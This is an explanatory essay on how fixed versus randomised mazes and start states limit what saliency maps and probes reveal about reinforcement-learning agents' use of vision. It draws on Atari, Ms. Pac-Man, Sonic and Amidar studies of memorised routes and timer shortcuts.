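# Fixed and randomised mazes and starting positions in the study of what reinforcement-learning agents see

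## What does it mean to say that an agent uses what it sees?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Many such agents take in images and choose their actions with a neural network, and researchers have several methods for finding which parts of those images matter to the network. Mazes are a common test bed for this work. Before training, the experimenter has to decide whether to keep the maze and the agent's starting position fixed or to vary one or both. This choice limits what anyone can later conclude about the agent's vision.

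### An agent in a maze

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues trained agents to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes. At each time step the agent received an observation, which was an 84 × 84 pixel colour image of the view from where it stood, and chose one of eight actions, such as turning slightly or accelerating forwards. Its reward was 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 or 2 points for each piece of fruit it collected along the way. After each visit to the goal, the agent reappeared somewhere else in the maze and had to find its way back. One run up to the time limit is called an episode, and it lasted 3,600 steps in the small mazes (5 × 10 squares).

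The layout is the arrangement of walls, objects and goals. The start state is the position, orientation and other conditions in which an episode begins. In the mazes that Mirowski and colleagues labelled "static", the layout stayed the same throughout training but the agent's starting place changed. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018), which used the same maze software, also treated the starting place as a setting, with the agent reappearing after each goal either at a fixed place or at a random one.

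The agent's network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each available action, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. The value function estimates the reward still to come. Training pushes the policy towards a higher expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the maze agents, the value estimate rose as the agent approached the goal.

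The return does not specify how the agent should find the goal. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledged that, because they did not train the agent directly to work out its position or build a map, a high score was not necessarily good evidence that it could do either. They therefore also looked inside the network.

### Partial views, memory and past actions

A first-person view leaves most of the maze out. Two corridors may look alike, and the goal is usually behind a wall. This is partial observability: the agent receives only part of the environment's state. The same problem arises in simpler games. As Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, pointed out, one frame of the video game Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the formal model of a task of this kind.)

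The usual remedy is to give the agent memory. A recurrent agent's network carries a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from one time step to the next and updates it by a rule of the form hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where oₜ is the current observation. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a widely used version. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) reported that adding recurrence to a game-playing network helped it estimate the game's state when the screen did not fully show it.

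Past images are often insufficient without past actions. Suppose that two dead ends look identical and lie on opposite sides of a junction. The view cannot tell the agent which one it is in, but a record that it turned left at the junction settles the matter. In the formal theory, an ideal agent keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every state it might be in. After action a and new observation z, its belief in a state s′ becomes proportional to

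O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

O is the chance of getting that observation in s′, and T is the chance that the action led from s to s′. Both depend on the action, so Zhu and colleagues fed their network the previous action together with each image. A trained network's hidden state has to serve a similar purpose to this formula, though the network does not compute it explicitly. The most capable agents in the maze study received their previous action, their previous reward and their own velocity as well as the image.

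These extra inputs matter when studying what the agent sees, because a recurrent agent can hold accurate information about its position that comes from its own movements and not from the current image.

### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map shows which parts of the input most affect a network's output. The analyst picks an output, such as the score for "turn left" or the value estimate, and gives each pixel a number for how much it affects that output. Brighter areas mark larger numbers. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for making these maps into three families.

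A gradient map shows the size of ∂f/∂xᵢ for each pixel xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such maps to explain image classifiers. With a recurrent agent, the calculation can continue backwards through the memory to score the pixels of earlier frames too. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) did this for games in which the current frame held everything needed to judge the value. The gradients still spread over earlier frames, including frames with no useful information. An input's influence on the output is therefore a poor guide to whether it was relevant to the task.

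Perturbation methods alter the image and measure the effect. An early version, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered part of the picture and recorded how a classifier's output changed. The cover can be a problem in itself, since a grey square adds edges and a colour that were not there before. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a local blur instead, for agents that played Atari video games. Their procedure runs as follows:

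1. Run the network on the real frame and record its raw score for each action.
2. Blur a small region of the frame, leaving the rest as it was, and run the network again.
3. Take half the squared distance between the two lists of scores, S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², as the saliency of that region.
4. Repeat for regions across the whole frame.

They made a separate map for the value estimate in the same way, and the two maps often highlighted different things. They preferred blurring to gradients because a gradient can point towards changes that turn the frame into something the game would never display. A blur can be interpreted simply as making the location of whatever lies under it less certain.

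The remaining family is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). It passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Under the simple rule that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes, each neuron's share is divided among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their activity and the strength of their connections. If a neuron has 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activity, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small losses to bias terms, so the relevance that reaches a pixel can be read as that pixel's share of the output. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) extends the method to recurrent networks.

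Saliency maps cannot be checked against a known correct answer, and different methods can produce different maps of the same decision. Beylier and colleagues therefore repeat their main analyses with several methods. They also test behaviour because, in their view, attention profiles alone cannot establish that a policy makes functional use of a feature.

### How a probe is trained and scored

A probe is a small model that estimates a quantity, such as position, from an agent's internal activations. Mirowski and colleagues divided their small mazes into 50 squares and trained a linear probe to predict which one the agent was in. At each time step, the probe computed a weighted sum of the activations of the last memory layer for every square and turned the 50 sums into probabilities. The maze software records where the agent is, so training could adjust the weights until the correct square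 tended to get the highest probability. The researchers blocked the training signal from passing back into the agent's own network, so training the probe did not change that network. The probe's accuracy is the percentage of time steps at which it predicts the right square.

A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Guessing among 50 equally common squares is right 2% of the time, but guessing is much easier if the agent spends half its time in one corridor. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the baselines that researchers use with language models, most of which also apply to reinforcement-learning agents. One is to always guess the most common answer. Another is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which often does surprisingly well. A third, from Hewitt and Liang, is to train the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise.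 The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its accuracy mainly reflects its ability to memorise.

### Contained, encoded and used

Suppose that a blue painting hangs beside the corridor that leads to the goal. Someone who says that the agent "sees" the painting could mean any of these:

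- The image contains the information. An observer with nothing but the image could work out which corridor to take. This is a fact about the maze and the camera, and it would hold if there were no agent.
- The network encodes the information. An observer with nothing but the network's activations could work out which corridor to take.
- The behaviour depends on the information. If the painting hung beside a different corridor and all else stayed the same, the agent would choose differently.

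People often mistake one of these for the next, and neuroscientists have long had to guard against this. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, give the example of the retina. A powerful enough decoder could classify pictures from recordings of retinal cells, since the retina has information about the whole visual scene, but nobody would conclude that the retina's purpose is to classify pictures. Neural activity beyond the retina can also carry information that the animal doesn't use. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* cites work in which a decoder told stimuli apart from neural activity more accurately than the animal's behaviour did. *MINT*, a software toolbox for analysing neural recordings, includes a separate measure for the part of the encoded information that informs behaviour.

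Artificial networks show the same gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained language models on data where a certain property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Memory makes it even easier for a network to hold information it doesn't use. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents an untrained recurrent network with random weights, and the agents could still recall inputs from hundreds of steps earlier. A hidden state can therefore retain much of the past without training having selected any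 of it as useful.

In the maze study, a probe predicted the agent's square correctly 87.8% of the time for a plain recurrent agent and 68.5% of the time for a more elaborate one, in a maze shaped like the letter I. Yet the elaborate agent scored higher, at 252 against 203. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that opposite arms of this maze call for the same movements, so an agent can perform well without registering exactly where it is. The two agents also differed in other respects, so the comparison is only suggestive. Across their mazes in general, the researchers found that accuracy and score rose together.

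Probes test what a network encodes. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because it may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot read. Saliency maps give better evidence of what the agent uses, since they start from its output, but this evidence is still incomplete. Blurring the painting may shift the action scores without changing which action scores highest. Even if the action does change, the map does not show whether the agent treats the painting as a sign of the goal wherever it hangs or only recognises one familiar view.

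### What a confound is

A confound is a factor that varies together with the thing under study, so a result that seems to come from one may come from the other. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with a probe trained to detect a concept that was absent from the representation. When the concept was uncorrelated with the feature that the representation did contain, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. As the experimenters raised the correlation in the data, the accuracy rose too, because the probe was using the correlated feature.

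Greydanus and colleagues deliberately introduced a confound by adding a few "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, which revealed the move an expert agent would make. They trained one set of agents on these frames and a control set on frames with random values in the same pixels. Both sets played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. Saliency maps showed the difference: the first set responded to the hints and the control set to the game. This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a shortcut that occupies a particular place in the image. Many shortcuts have no such place. For example, the number of steps since the start of an episode does not appear on the screen.

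The general solution is to vary one factor while holding the others fixed. The POPGym Arcade games of Wang and colleagues come in pairs that differ only in whether the screen shows everything the agent needs. Two memory designs earned almost the same average return on the versions with missing information, 0.469 and 0.471. Comparison with the full versions revealed that the first design handled missing information better but lost more performance simply from having a memory module.

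In a maze with one layout and one start state, an agent that has settled into a route can earn full reward by repeating it from memory, and its position, the current image, its past actions and the number of steps taken all change together. The claim that the image contains the information still holds in a narrow sense, since the painting marks the way to the goal, but only in this maze, where any other object in the same place would mark it equally well. The claim that the network encodes position may also be true, but the source of that information is in doubt, because a probe could identify the right square from a step count as well as from what the agent sees. The claim that behaviour depends on the image is weakened most, because an agent that ignored the image could take the same actions and earn the same score. Varying the start while keeping the layout breaks the link between step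 count and position, but each view is still tied to the one place in the maze where it occurs.

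## Why can an agent succeed in a fixed maze without looking?

Repeating a memorised route works reliably only if the maze has deterministic dynamics as well as a fixed layout and start state: the same action in the same state must always have the same result. In symbols, the next state is sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) and the image is oₜ = g(sₜ), with no chance in either f or g. The argument that reward cannot then reveal whether an agent uses its images has four steps:

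1. The start state never changes, so the state at step t depends only on the actions before step t.
2. An agent that has settled into a successful route takes the same actions in every episode. It therefore reaches the same state at step t every time and receives the same image there. Along the route, the image is a function of the step number.
3. Someone who knows the step number could look up the image in a list without seeing it. Seeing it tells them nothing new about which action comes next.
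4. The return depends only on the states and actions. Two policies that produce the same actions earn the same return, even if one works from the image and the other from the step number. Training on reward alone has no basis for preferring either.

Conditional mutual information states the third step exactly. Let A be the action that the route requires, O the image and T the step number. Then

I(A; O | T) = H(A | T) − H(A | T, O),

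where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(A | T) is the uncertainty about the right action for someone who knows the step number, and H(A | T, O) is what remains once they see the image as well. On a fixed route both are zero, so I(A; O | T) = 0. For someone who has lost count of the steps, the relevant quantity is I(A; O) = H(A) − H(A | O), which can be large. The image can therefore be a very good guide to the right action and still be redundant.

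Successful episodes in a fixed maze do not show what the policy responds to, because different explanations predict exactly the same episodes. Statisticians call this a failure of identification.

### A five-move route

For example, an agent might have to follow a corridor through a grid with columns A to D and rows 1 to 3. The corridor has no branches and runs from the start at A1 through A2, B2, C2 and C3 to the goal at D3, which is worth 10 points. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into a wall. It sees a different view from each square before the goal.

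| Step | Square | View | Clock policy | Image policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 | bare wall | step 0 → up | bare wall → up |
| 1 | A2 | lamp | step 1 → right | lamp → right |
| 2 | B2 | red door | step 2 → right | red door → right |
| 3 | C2 | blue painting | step 3 → up | blue painting → up |
| 4 | C3 | window | step 4 → right | window → right |

Both policies reach the goal on the fifth move and earn a return of 10γ⁴. The route has three moves right and two up, so the entropy of the action is 0.97 bits. The view determines the action, so I(A; O) = 0.97 bits. The step number also determines the action, so the view adds no information once the step number is known, and I(A; O | T) = 0.

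Every view on this route is different, so someone who sees the view learns nothing more about the action from the step number, and I(A; T | O) is also zero. The argument therefore establishes only that a trained agent's success is not evidence of whether it uses or ignores its images.

Many policies besides the two in the table would also succeed. A policy that receives both the step number and the view has to assign an action to each of 25 combinations, but the route visits only five of them. Reward does not constrain the actions assigned to the other 20, such as seeing the lamp at step 3. With four possible actions for each, about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies (4²⁰) earn the same return.

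The clock policy and the image policy differ only in what they do away from the route. If the agent's first move goes wrong and it pushes left into the wall, the clock policy still continues with right, right, up, right. The first two of these moves also hit a wall, so after five moves the agent is at B2, three squares short of the goal. Under the image policy, the agent still sees the bare wall, so it moves up and reaches the goal one move late.

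If a second blue painting replaced the lamp at A2, the image policy would need to go right at one painting and up at an identical one. No fixed rule from view to action can do that, but the clock policy would still work. Partial observability can therefore make counting steps the better strategy.

### Four policies and the networks that can carry them out

At least four kinds of policy can solve a fixed maze:

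- A clock policy chooses actions by how many steps have passed, whatever the image shows: aₜ = c(t). It is a form of open-loop control, in which nothing that the agent senses affects what it does next.
- Dead reckoning means keeping track of position from one's own past movements and collisions, without sight. After the failed move in the grid, an agent of this kind would register that it had not left A1 and would go up.
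- An image-lookup policy recognises particular training images and recalls the action that goes with each. The image policy in the table needs only five stored pairs.
- A general visual policy uses a visual cue in a way that carries over to layouts it has never met. "Take the opening beside the blue painting" would be such a policy if it worked wherever the painting hung.

A trained network can also combine these strategies, for example by counting steps along a corridor and checking the image at a junction. Image lookup and a general visual policy are particularly hard to tell apart in a fixed maze, because both may produce the same action in every square the agent can reach, including those it reaches by mistake.

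A network's design limits which of these policies it can learn. A feed-forward network that receives one image at a time has no memory, so the same image always produces the same action probabilities. It cannot count steps or add up its past movements, so it has to use the image to follow a route with turns, though it may do so only by memorising an action for each image. A network that receives the last few frames together can also detect motion, but it has no memory of anything earlier.

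The one exception is when the image itself shows how much time has passed, as in the many video games that display a timer or a steadily rising score. A memoryless network that responded to those digits would depend entirely on the image but still choose its actions according to the elapsed time.

A recurrent network can learn any of the four policies, and even a small one can count. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, built an artificial task called Blind in which the right action followed a fixed schedule and the observations gave no information about it. A recurrent network with eight memory units learned the schedule perfectly. It learned by copying correct actions rather than from reward, so the experiment shows that a network of this size can count, but not that it would learn to do so through reinforcement learning.

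Dead reckoning also needs memory and a record of what the agent did, such as the previous action and velocity that Mirowski and colleagues supplied. Researchers have trained agents without vision to navigate this way. A transformer, which processes a window of past steps together, can also count steps if each one is labelled with its position in the episode.

### Open-loop play in Atari games

The best evidence that these policies can succeed in practice comes from Atari 2600 games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues) presented a platform that lets learning programs play hundreds of them. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the platform was fully deterministic: each game began in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always had the same outcome. The original console had no source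 of randomness. According to *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015), many programmers relied instead on the unpredictable time a person waits at the title screen before starting. A learning program that always starts on the same frame removes this variation.

Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits determinism in games. It stores every history of play it has tried in a tree. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once after a given history is enough to learn its result. The Brute then follows the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. The researchers compared it with two methods that learn from the screen. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), a feed-forward network that receives four frames at a time, and the other was Sarsa, a simpler learner that here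 used hand-designed visual features. Each method played for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

The Brute won two of the five games by a wide margin. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Its scores collapse if the environment sometimes repeats the previous action, as expected of a memorised sequence. A game it fails at may still be playable without sight. In Freeway, for example, the player scores only by getting all the way across a road, which random moves rarely achieve, so the Brute may not have found a good sequence to memorise.

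The Brute is a search procedure that its designers built to memorise. Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, showed that neural networks can also memorise. They evolved feed-forward networks on 61 games over 150 generations, keeping and altering the ones that scored best. Some networks received the locations of the objects on the screen. Others received grids of random numbers that were unrelated to the game but came in the same order in every episode. Each grid therefore worked as a time stamp, and a network could learn which action to take when it appeared.

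The networks that received noise scored far better than random play and about as well as earlier Sarsa agents that had real information about the game. Networks that received object locations did better than those that received noise. The most successful evolutionary method averaged 0.67 standard deviations above the mean of all the methods compared when given object locations, and 0.09 above it when given noise. Only one of the methods could handle raw screen pixels, and it did not score significantly better with them than with noise.

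These networks had no memory, so they had to get the time from their input, but recurrent networks can keep track of it internally. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, examined recurrent policies for seven deterministic Atari games. They converted each network into a Moore machine, which is a finite set of memory states, each with an action and a rule for choosing the next state given the current image. A state is a decision point if the next state depends on the image.

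They then removed all but one of the branches at each decision point, so the image no longer had any influence. They made two machines per game, at different levels of detail, and could remove every decision point from all 14 without lowering the score. One of the Space Invaders machines went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. Three machines, two for Boxing and one for Pong, had no decision points to begin with. In three simpler control tasks, some decision points always remained. For one version of Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft safely, pruning only reduced them from 195 to 184.

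Part of this result follows from determinism alone. If a fixed policy plays a deterministic game, anyone can record its actions and replay them for the same score. Danesh and colleagues also showed that the networks' own memory states were enough to produce the sequence. Their machines consist of states and images from recorded play, so they can't be used to tell how the networks would react to an image that never came up. Before pruning, most of the machines did respond to the image, but those responses made no difference to the score.

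### Ms. Pac-Man from a fixed start

Ms. Pac-Man is the Atari game closest to the maze problem. The player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts, and the game uses only four layouts. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on this game. The agent splits the reward into parts, with a separate value estimate for each pellet, ghost and fruit, and adds up these estimates to choose its next move. A program extracts the positions of the objects from the screen and gives them to the agent.

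The agent was tested in two ways. The first was meant to vary the start by making the agent do nothing for a random number of moves, but the controls in Ms. Pac-Man have no effect until after those moves, so every game began identically. The second started the agent at random points in games that a person had played.

In another experiment, they deliberately exploited the fixed start by adding a component that recorded every sequence of actions the agent had used to complete a level without losing a life. When the same level came up again, the component gave the recorded actions such a high value that the agent always chose them.

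| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| A3C, a standard method, from pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture with recorded actions | 999,990 | not reported |

The agent with recorded actions reached 999,990 points in fewer than 3,000 episodes. This is the highest possible score, because the counter returns to zero at a million. The highest recorded human score was 266,330. Replaying actions worked even though the ghosts move, because they repeat their movements if the player does the same. van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that this form of memory does not generalise and used it only for this experiment.

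The ordinary version of the agent lost only 6% of its score when the start varied, so it was not relying on one memorised sequence. The version that replayed its actions scored about 40 times as much from the fixed start, so that score alone would rank the agent that generalises less as the better player. The researchers built the recording component by hand, so the experiment measures how much a fixed start can reward memorisation, but not how readily a network would learn to memorise without such a component.

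### Exploration noise

The main objection to the argument is that reinforcement-learning agents have to try different actions to learn, and they choose some of these at random. Random actions push them off the route, where a clock policy fails but an agent that uses its images can recover. Training should therefore reward some use of the image even if the maze and the start never change.

This objection is correct, but it matters mainly on long routes. Suppose each move in the grid has a 1% chance of going wrong. At step 1 the agent is then usually at A2, where it should go right, but one time in a hundred it is still at A1, where it should go up. The step number therefore no longer determines the correct move, and the image adds about 0.08 bits of information about it. This advantage is small, because 95% of five-move episodes contain no wrong move. It grows quickly on longer routes, since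 only 37% of 100-move episodes and fewer than 1% of 500-move episodes would be free of errors.

An agent that samples its actions from its own probabilities can also reduce the noise. As it becomes more certain of its route, it makes fewer random moves, so it gains less reward from being able to recover from them.

An agent can recover from errors without sight. With deterministic dynamics, its position depends only on the start state and the actions it has taken, including random ones. An agent that receives its previous action and has enough memory can therefore work out where it is after any number of errors. Exploration noise can disrupt a policy that depends only on the time step, but it doesn't prevent this tracking, known as dead reckoning. Given the full list of past actions, the image again adds no information about which action to take: I(A; O | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = 0.

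A clock policy can sometimes recover from a mistake without looking. If the agent in the grid gets its first move wrong and runs through its five moves twice, it reaches the goal on the tenth move, while the image policy reaches it on the sixth. With γ = 0.99, their returns are 9.14 and 9.51 respectively.

Hausknecht and Stone compared two Atari agents, one evolved in fully deterministic games and the other in games where one action in 200 was random. The first did much worse when even one action in 200 was random. The second scored lower in the deterministic games but tolerated noise better, so a little noise in training changed what the agents learned. However, the second agent also did much worse when games began after a random wait, so it had not learned to cope with unfamiliar situations in general. Each comparison rests on one evaluation per game.

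More noise does not guarantee a general visual policy either. In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) trained a large-scale version of DQN that always took at least a tenth of its actions at random. Its average score in Ms. Pac-Man was 3,234 from the usual start but 1,263 from points in a human expert's games, while the human score fell by only 2%. In Pong, the network's score fell only from 18.3 to 16.7. The network had no long-term memory and could not count steps, so it must have used the image in both games. In Ms. Pac-Man, much of what it had learned seems to have applied only to situations like those it met in training, as one would expect if it had partly memorised which actions to take for familiar images.

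## What does a saliency map show when the route is memorised?

A clock policy and an image-lookup policy can take the same actions along the same route, but they should produce different saliency maps.

A policy that acts only on the step number should produce a blank map. Its output does not depend on the image, so the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is zero for every pixel, and blurring part of the frame does not change the action scores. Few trained networks would ignore the image completely, because reward does not penalise a weak response to the image that never changes the action. Suppose that at A2, the second square of the five-move route, the step count adds 5 to the score for going right, the lamp adds 0.2 and a crack in the wall adds 0.02. If a blur removes the lamp's contribution, the lamp's saliency is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The crack's saliency is 0.0002. The agent would go right without either.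 However, analysts often rescale a map so that its largest value appears at full brightness, and the lamp would then stand out, with 100 times the crack's saliency. Another training run, starting from different random weights, might have favoured the crack. When a policy relies almost entirely on the step number, its saliency should therefore be weak in absolute terms and its location arbitrary.

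An image-lookup policy should produce strong saliency on whatever distinguishes the current view from views that require a different action. In the grid, the agent goes up at the bare wall and right at the lamp. If blurring the lamp makes the view resemble the bare wall, the score for going up should overtake the score for going right, so the lamp gets high saliency. The blue painting at C2 might get much less, even though the agent has memorised that view too. Blurring it could also leave something like a bare wall, but the agent goes up at both the painting and the bare wall, so the scores need not change much.

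In a video game, the feature that best identifies the current moment may be a timer or a running score. In a maze, it is more likely to be a landmark, which an agent with a general visual policy would also respond to. A landmark highlighted on the saliency map therefore cannot show whether the agent has memorised the route or learned a general policy. Agents trained on 1 maze and on 1,000 mazes have produced similar heat maps.

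### The timer in Sonic

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports saliency maps for agents trained on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for moving forwards, and tested on 11 new ones. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top-left corner, along with clouds and other parts of the background. These don't affect how the character runs or jumps, but they change as it moves through the level. The game is deterministic, so each time on the clock corresponds to a particular point in a practised run, and the scenery scrolls backwards as the character advances.

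Two experiments followed up on the saliency maps. In one, the researchers hid everything except the scoreboard. Agents could still reach a training reward of 5,000, the level to which agents that saw the whole screen had been trained. In the other, the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle throughout training. Average reward on the new levels rose by about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40.

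The scoreboard-only agents prove that the timer and score are enough for success in training, but not that an agent with the whole screen relies on them. The gain on new levels is better evidence of that, since covering an irrelevant corner of the screen should make little difference. It is a modest gain, though. Test reward stayed far below 5,000 even with the scoreboard covered, so the agents had probably overfitted in other ways too. (Test runs began from various positions, so the training and test figures are not strictly comparable.)

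A linear model in the same study shows why reward leaves the matter open. Let s be the true state of the game and let the best action be a = Ps, where P is a fixed matrix. The agent observes two transformed copies of the state. One is x = Us, which works the same way in every level. The other is y = Vs, where V differs from level to level, as scenery does. Neither transformation loses information: UᵀU = VᵀV = I, the identity matrix. In a single training level, the agent can then use any policy of the form

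a = αPUᵀx + (1 − α)PVᵀy = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps.

Every value of α produces the same actions and the same reward. The gradient of the action with respect to the scenery is (1 − α)PVᵀ, so a gradient map could show anything from no reliance on the scenery to total reliance on it, and would be accurate in each case. In a new level with a different V, only α = 1 is guaranteed to give the right action. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random initial weights does not remove the scenery term, so some loss on new levels is unavoidable.

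*Graying the black box* (2016) had already proposed training an agent without the pixels that display the score, an experiment like the one with the black rectangle. The paper's saliency maps suggested that game-playing agents used the score to estimate value. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the second screen looks just like the first except for the score, so an agent that had overfitted to the score might fail to recognise a familiar situation.

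### Explanations that nobody tested

Follow-up experiments of this kind were rare. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for reinforcement learning. In 11 of the papers, it found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with an experiment to check the explanation.

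Two of those three came from *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018), and both bear on memorisation. The agent in that paper compared each frame with a set of stored patterns, which a second network could turn back into pictures. For Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures contained yellow blobs in particular places, as if the agent had memorised positions of the player and an action for each. When the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training, it left the pellet uneaten and continued with its usual moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation of ships by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent used the same approach and failed.

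The Space Invaders result is the stronger evidence of the two, because an agent that understood the whole screen might still have had some reason to pass up one pellet. Saliency maps helped in choosing what to change, but the evidence in both cases is how the agent behaved after the change, so neither result depends on the maps.

Atrey and colleagues ran the same kind of check on a well-known claim about Breakout. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it, and the tunnel is bright on their saliency maps. Several researchers had concluded from this that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, the saliency should move with the tunnel.

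To test this, they needed to change the game itself, because a blur alters pixels without changing the game's state and can produce an image that the game would never display. They used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games whose state an experimenter can edit, to slide the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when the bricks moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and again the saliency did not follow the tunnel consistently.

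An image-lookup policy would produce roughly this result, since the network would respond to a tunnel where it usually made one. The result rules out that saliency marks tunnels wherever they occur. But the experiment measured only saliency, so it does not show whether the agent would have aimed at the displaced tunnel.

### Changing the score in Amidar

Amidar is a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. They suggested that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or built a lookup table that linked each score to an action.

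The lookup table was a reasonable hypothesis because the game is deterministic and the agent, which had no recurrent memory, could use the on-screen score as a clock. Each score would place the current moment between one gain and the next.

They altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples of each:

| Intervention | What the display showed |
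|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | The score went back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 appeared every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 stayed up for the whole game |
| Decreasing | The score began at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step |

All four interventions changed the agent's total reward, usually because it died early, and the loss varied between them. Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and random numbers, which made the score jump about, as the interventions that degraded the agent's play. Throughout the game, the saliency of the score stayed close to what it was in unaltered play.

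They also checked whether reward and saliency departed from normal at the same moments. For saliency maps made by masking whole objects, the correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. They describe these as insignificant for all but one intervention, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The p-values are not very informative either way, since successive steps of a game are not independent. The correlations are weak, and even the largest accounts for under 8% of the variance.

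Altering the digits changed what the agent earned, which confirms that its play depended on the score, so the saliency map was right about that. The experiment does not settle whether the agent had a lookup table, because the other explanation also predicts that a false score would do harm, and unfamiliar digits may simply have disrupted the network. The simplest kind of lookup table, which chooses actions from the score alone, fits the results poorly. An agent using one should have failed at least as badly with a fixed score, which would have given the same action throughout the game. An agent whose table combined the score with the player's position could have done better.

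A sharper test would show the agent a score from another point on its route and check whether it makes the move that belongs to that point. Atrey and colleagues measured total reward, not individual moves. Their finding that saliency stayed the same is less surprising than it seems, because hiding the digits can shift the action scores by the same amount whether the digits are true or false, and whichever action they favour.

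Another of their results shows how a single deterministic episode can produce a misleading correlation. In 1,000 frames of Amidar, each of the five enemies was slightly more salient in blur-based maps when it was closer to the player, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations scattered between −0.13 and 0.13. In one recorded episode, an enemy's distance varies together with the time, the player's position and everything else on the screen, so the agent can seem to watch for nearby enemies even when distance has no influence.

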